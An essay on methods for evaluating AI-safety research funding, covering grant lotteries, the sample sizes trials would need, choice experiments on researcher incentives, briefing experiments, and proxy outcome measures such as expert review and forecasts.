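The Volkswagen Foundation used both a jury and a lottery to fund risky ideas in science and engineering. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* explains that from 2017 the jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number at random from all eligible proposals. Sixty percent of the projects in each group led to publications. DORA, an organisation that promotes better research assessment, reports in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) that patents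 and career effects were also very similar.

The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks because the programme funded only 183 projects, including those from before the lottery. Even if the jury had chosen half of them and the lottery the other half, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would have been about 14 percentage points. The comparison also tests only the jury's ranking. To measure the effect of the money, the foundation would have had to follow the proposals that entered the lottery but were not drawn.

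The British Academy could do that more easily. It made 244 small grants from over 1,200 applications in its 2025–26 round. In earlier rounds, about 60 percent of applicants passed the quality check and entered the draw. At that rate, more than 470 acceptable proposals lost by chance, and those applicants would make a good comparison group. But a lottery can change who applies. Applications have risen from around 600 a round to over 1,100 since the British Academy introduced it, so findings from the lottery may not hold for the people who applied before.

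The funder also has to decide which applications enter the lottery. Swiss panels that were allowed to draw lots for applications close to the funding line did so for only 8 of 134, according to *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*. A funder that enters every application above a minimum standard gets a larger sample, but it may then fund a proposal over one that is clearly better, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025).

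A funder with few staff might prefer to hold a lottery before it investigates any applicants. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimated that holding the lottery first cut the economic cost of a German programme by 68 percent. An AI-safety funder could hold a lottery among short outlines, but it would learn about the average applicant rather than about projects near the funding cutoff.

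Applicants may object to lotteries less than funders fear. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to a New Zealand scheme that has used a lottery since 2013, and 25 percent thought using one was inappropriate. The UK Metascience Unit considers the evidence too weak to call partial lotteries a highly effective way to fund research. Even if a lottery chose projects no better than a panel, it would still be worth holding occasionally because the funder would learn from it.

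### How many grants a trial needs

Suppose the team wants to tell a 50 percent success rate from a 30 percent one. It accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). The number of projects it needs in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p(1−p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p is their average. With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and p = 0.4, n is about 93.

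If both groups consist of funded projects, as in the Volkswagen comparison, the trial needs 186 grants. Coefficient Giving's main AI fund publicly listed 184 in 2025, so a full year's grants would be two short even if staff chose half of them by lot. If only a fifth of grant decisions are close enough to randomise, the trial would take about five years. Comparing lottery winners with losers instead would require only 93 funded projects, but the team would also need 93 unfunded applicants who agree to report on their work.

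A gap of 20 percentage points is also large. To detect a 10-point gap, between success rates of 50 and 40 percent, the team would need 388 projects in each group. Some losing projects will find money elsewhere. If 40 percent of them do, and then succeed as often as the winners, the losing group's success rate rises from 30 to 38 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the team needs 268 projects in each group.

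Differences between areas are even harder to detect when value depends on rare successes. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. If 4 percent of grants in one area are home runs and 2 percent in another, the first area could be twice as valuable, but the team would need about 1,140 grants in each to detect the difference. That is more than 12 years of grants at the 2025 rate.

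Trials of funding methods need many grants and many years in other fields too. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a trial at a large British funder of health research would need 264 funded projects from 1,320 applications, which would take 7.3 years to allocate. The final results, measured in benefits to patients, would arrive in about year 17, and running the trial might cost £1 million on top of the grants. A similar AI-safety trial that began now would produce its final results in 2043, too late for anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030. To get results sooner, several funders would have to pool their grants and settle for outcomes they can measure within two or three years.

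Stafford and colleagues also suggest shadow experiments, in which a funder tries out a new procedure on paper while deciding as usual. The Research on Research Institute (2026) has been recruiting funders for a shadow experiment on whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. AI-safety grantmakers could write down a prediction after the first conversation with an applicant and compare it with their decision after a full investigation. If the two nearly always matched, they could investigate less and fund more. This would take a few minutes per proposal, but it would test only whether quick judgements agree with slow ones, and both could be wrong.

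### What would make researchers change topic

The team could run a choice experiment to find out what it would cost to move people as well as money. Each researcher would see a series of pairs of imaginary jobs and pick one from each pair. The team would randomly vary the jobs' topic, salary, computing budget and contract length to learn how much each feature matters to researchers.

Suppose interpretability researchers choose between keeping their topic at their present salary and moving to multi-agent safety for b thousand dollars more a year, and that their answers fit

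chance of moving = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 0.04b))

With no raise, 12 percent of the interpretability researchers would move to multi-agent safety. Half would move for an extra $50,000, and 88 percent for an extra $100,000. Offering 40 of them $50,000 would attract about 20, at a cost of $1 million a year. The judges who scored proposals could then say whether moving 20 people would be worth that much.

Paying 300 researchers $50 each to take a survey would cost $15,000, and the study would take a few months of somebody's time. But people may say they would move and then not do it. The team could reduce this problem by offering a few participants, drawn at random, a real fellowship on the terms they chose. Myers avoided it by studying which grants scientists applied for, though that works only where funders have already offered money for a change of topic. Professors may care more about funding for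 their students than about their own pay, so their questions would need to differ from those for junior researchers.

### A test for misdirecting confusion

None of the studies so far can separate confusion from disagreement. To do that, the team would ask grantmakers and donors to divide a real budget of, say, $10 million among 20 proposals and record their plans. The team would then brief a randomly chosen half of the participants. This group would learn what each applicant means by terms such as "alignment", see how much money each area already gets according to the shared record, and ask the applicants factual questions. People with opposing worldviews would check the briefing for slant beforehand. The other half would spend the same time rereading the proposals. Everyone would then divide the budget again.

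The second group is essential because people change their minds without learning anything new. Sempere's researchers often contradicted themselves when they switched methods. About a month later, they held an hour's discussion, after which their estimates mostly agreed, but there was no comparison group that skipped the discussion. They may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. One person's final range for a grant was also so wide, from 0.1 to 1,000, that it would overlap with almost any estimate.

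Suppose the briefed participants move 18 percent of their money between proposals and the others move 11 percent. The briefing then caused about 7 percent of the budget to move, and participants would have moved the other 11 percent anyway. The loss from the original division is probably much smaller than 7 percent, because moving money between projects of similar value changes little. To estimate the loss, the team could ask each briefed participant what smaller budget, divided the new way, would do as much good as the full $10 million divided the old way. An answer of $9.8 million would put the loss at 2 percent.

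If the share of money people move typically varies by 15 points from person to person, detecting that 7-point difference would take over 70 people in each group. Hazell guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on AI-safety grants, so the team would have to include new donors, such as the Anthropic employees who can begin giving in 2027. New donors are probably less familiar with the field, so a large effect among them would be weak evidence of one among experienced grantmakers. The team should therefore report results for new donors and experienced grantmakers separately. With 150 participants at four hours each and $100 an hour, the sessions would cost $60,000.

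Participants may also move money just because they think the organisers expect it. Using a real budget makes this less likely, and the team could check six months later whether the participants' other grants had also changed. Training programmes could run a similar test by asking applicants to rank research topics before and after a briefing.

### Outcomes nobody can observe

The hardest objection to these studies is that many AI-safety funders want to prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. If the world is safe in 2040, that could be because the research worked or because there was never any danger. Randomising every grant wouldn't show which, because a project that prevented a disaster would prevent it for funded and unfunded applicants alike, leaving no difference in outcome between the two groups.

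The blind scoring and the test for confusion largely avoid this objection, since they look for changes that people would prefer by their own standards. But judges who share a mistake could all prefer the wrong swap. The lotteries and the comparisons at the funding bar can't avoid the objection, because they need some substitute for the real outcome.

The choice of substitute measure can change whether funding looks successful. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) found that American education researchers published more papers after winning federal grants, but that their papers averaged about 9 to 15 fewer citations each, depending on the division that funded them. The evidence for the drop was weak in one of the four divisions.

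Expert review several years later is the most flexible substitute, because reviewers can consider a failed project's useful lessons or a policy paper's influence. It also takes fairly little work, roughly 3 to 5 hours of people's time per grant in Sempere's experiment. But the answers can depend on very uncertain steps. For example, Sempere estimated how far GovAI, the group behind the Oxford grant, had reduced the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. The estimate combined a 12 percent chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30 percent chance that someone builds it in Britain, a 90 percent chance that the builder is DeepMind, and a 5-point improvement in the chance that it goes well. Those figures multiply to 0.16 percent, although Sempere reported 0.081 percent. A version using ranges instead of single numbers came to 0.52 percent. Reviewers should at least work separately, show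 their calculations, and not know which projects won a lottery.

Sempere based the 5-point improvement mostly on Allan Dafoe, GovAI's former leader, getting a senior job in strategy and governance at DeepMind. This is a form of the next substitute, use by developers. If a company adopts a grantee's monitoring tool, the work has at least reached the systems it was meant for, and the team can check this within a year or two. But companies also adopt things because they save money or please customers, so a tool that makes chatbots more polite may spread faster than one that catches deception. Work that aims to restrict the companies would score nothing, and someone who thinks safety research helps companies build dangerous systems sooner may count adoption as a harm. The team should use this measure only to compare projects meant for developers.

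Forecasts are useful because events eventually settle them. Open Philanthropy paid $121,124 for a tournament on AI progress, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. Suppose one worldview implies a 60 percent chance for each of a set of unrelated events, another implies 40 percent, and the first is right. After about 37 events, the evidence will typically favour the first by 20 to 1. But if both worldviews imply the same forecasts up to 2030, no number of questions about events before then will separate them. People who predict AI progress well may also not know which research would make AI safer.

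Forecasts about the projects themselves would be more useful for choosing grants. Before each decision, a grantmaker could estimate the chance that an outside team will reproduce the main result within two years, or that a reviewer with an opposing worldview will later call the grant worthwhile. Scoring these forecasts would show where the grantmaker's judgement is reliable and where the funder might do better to ask someone else.
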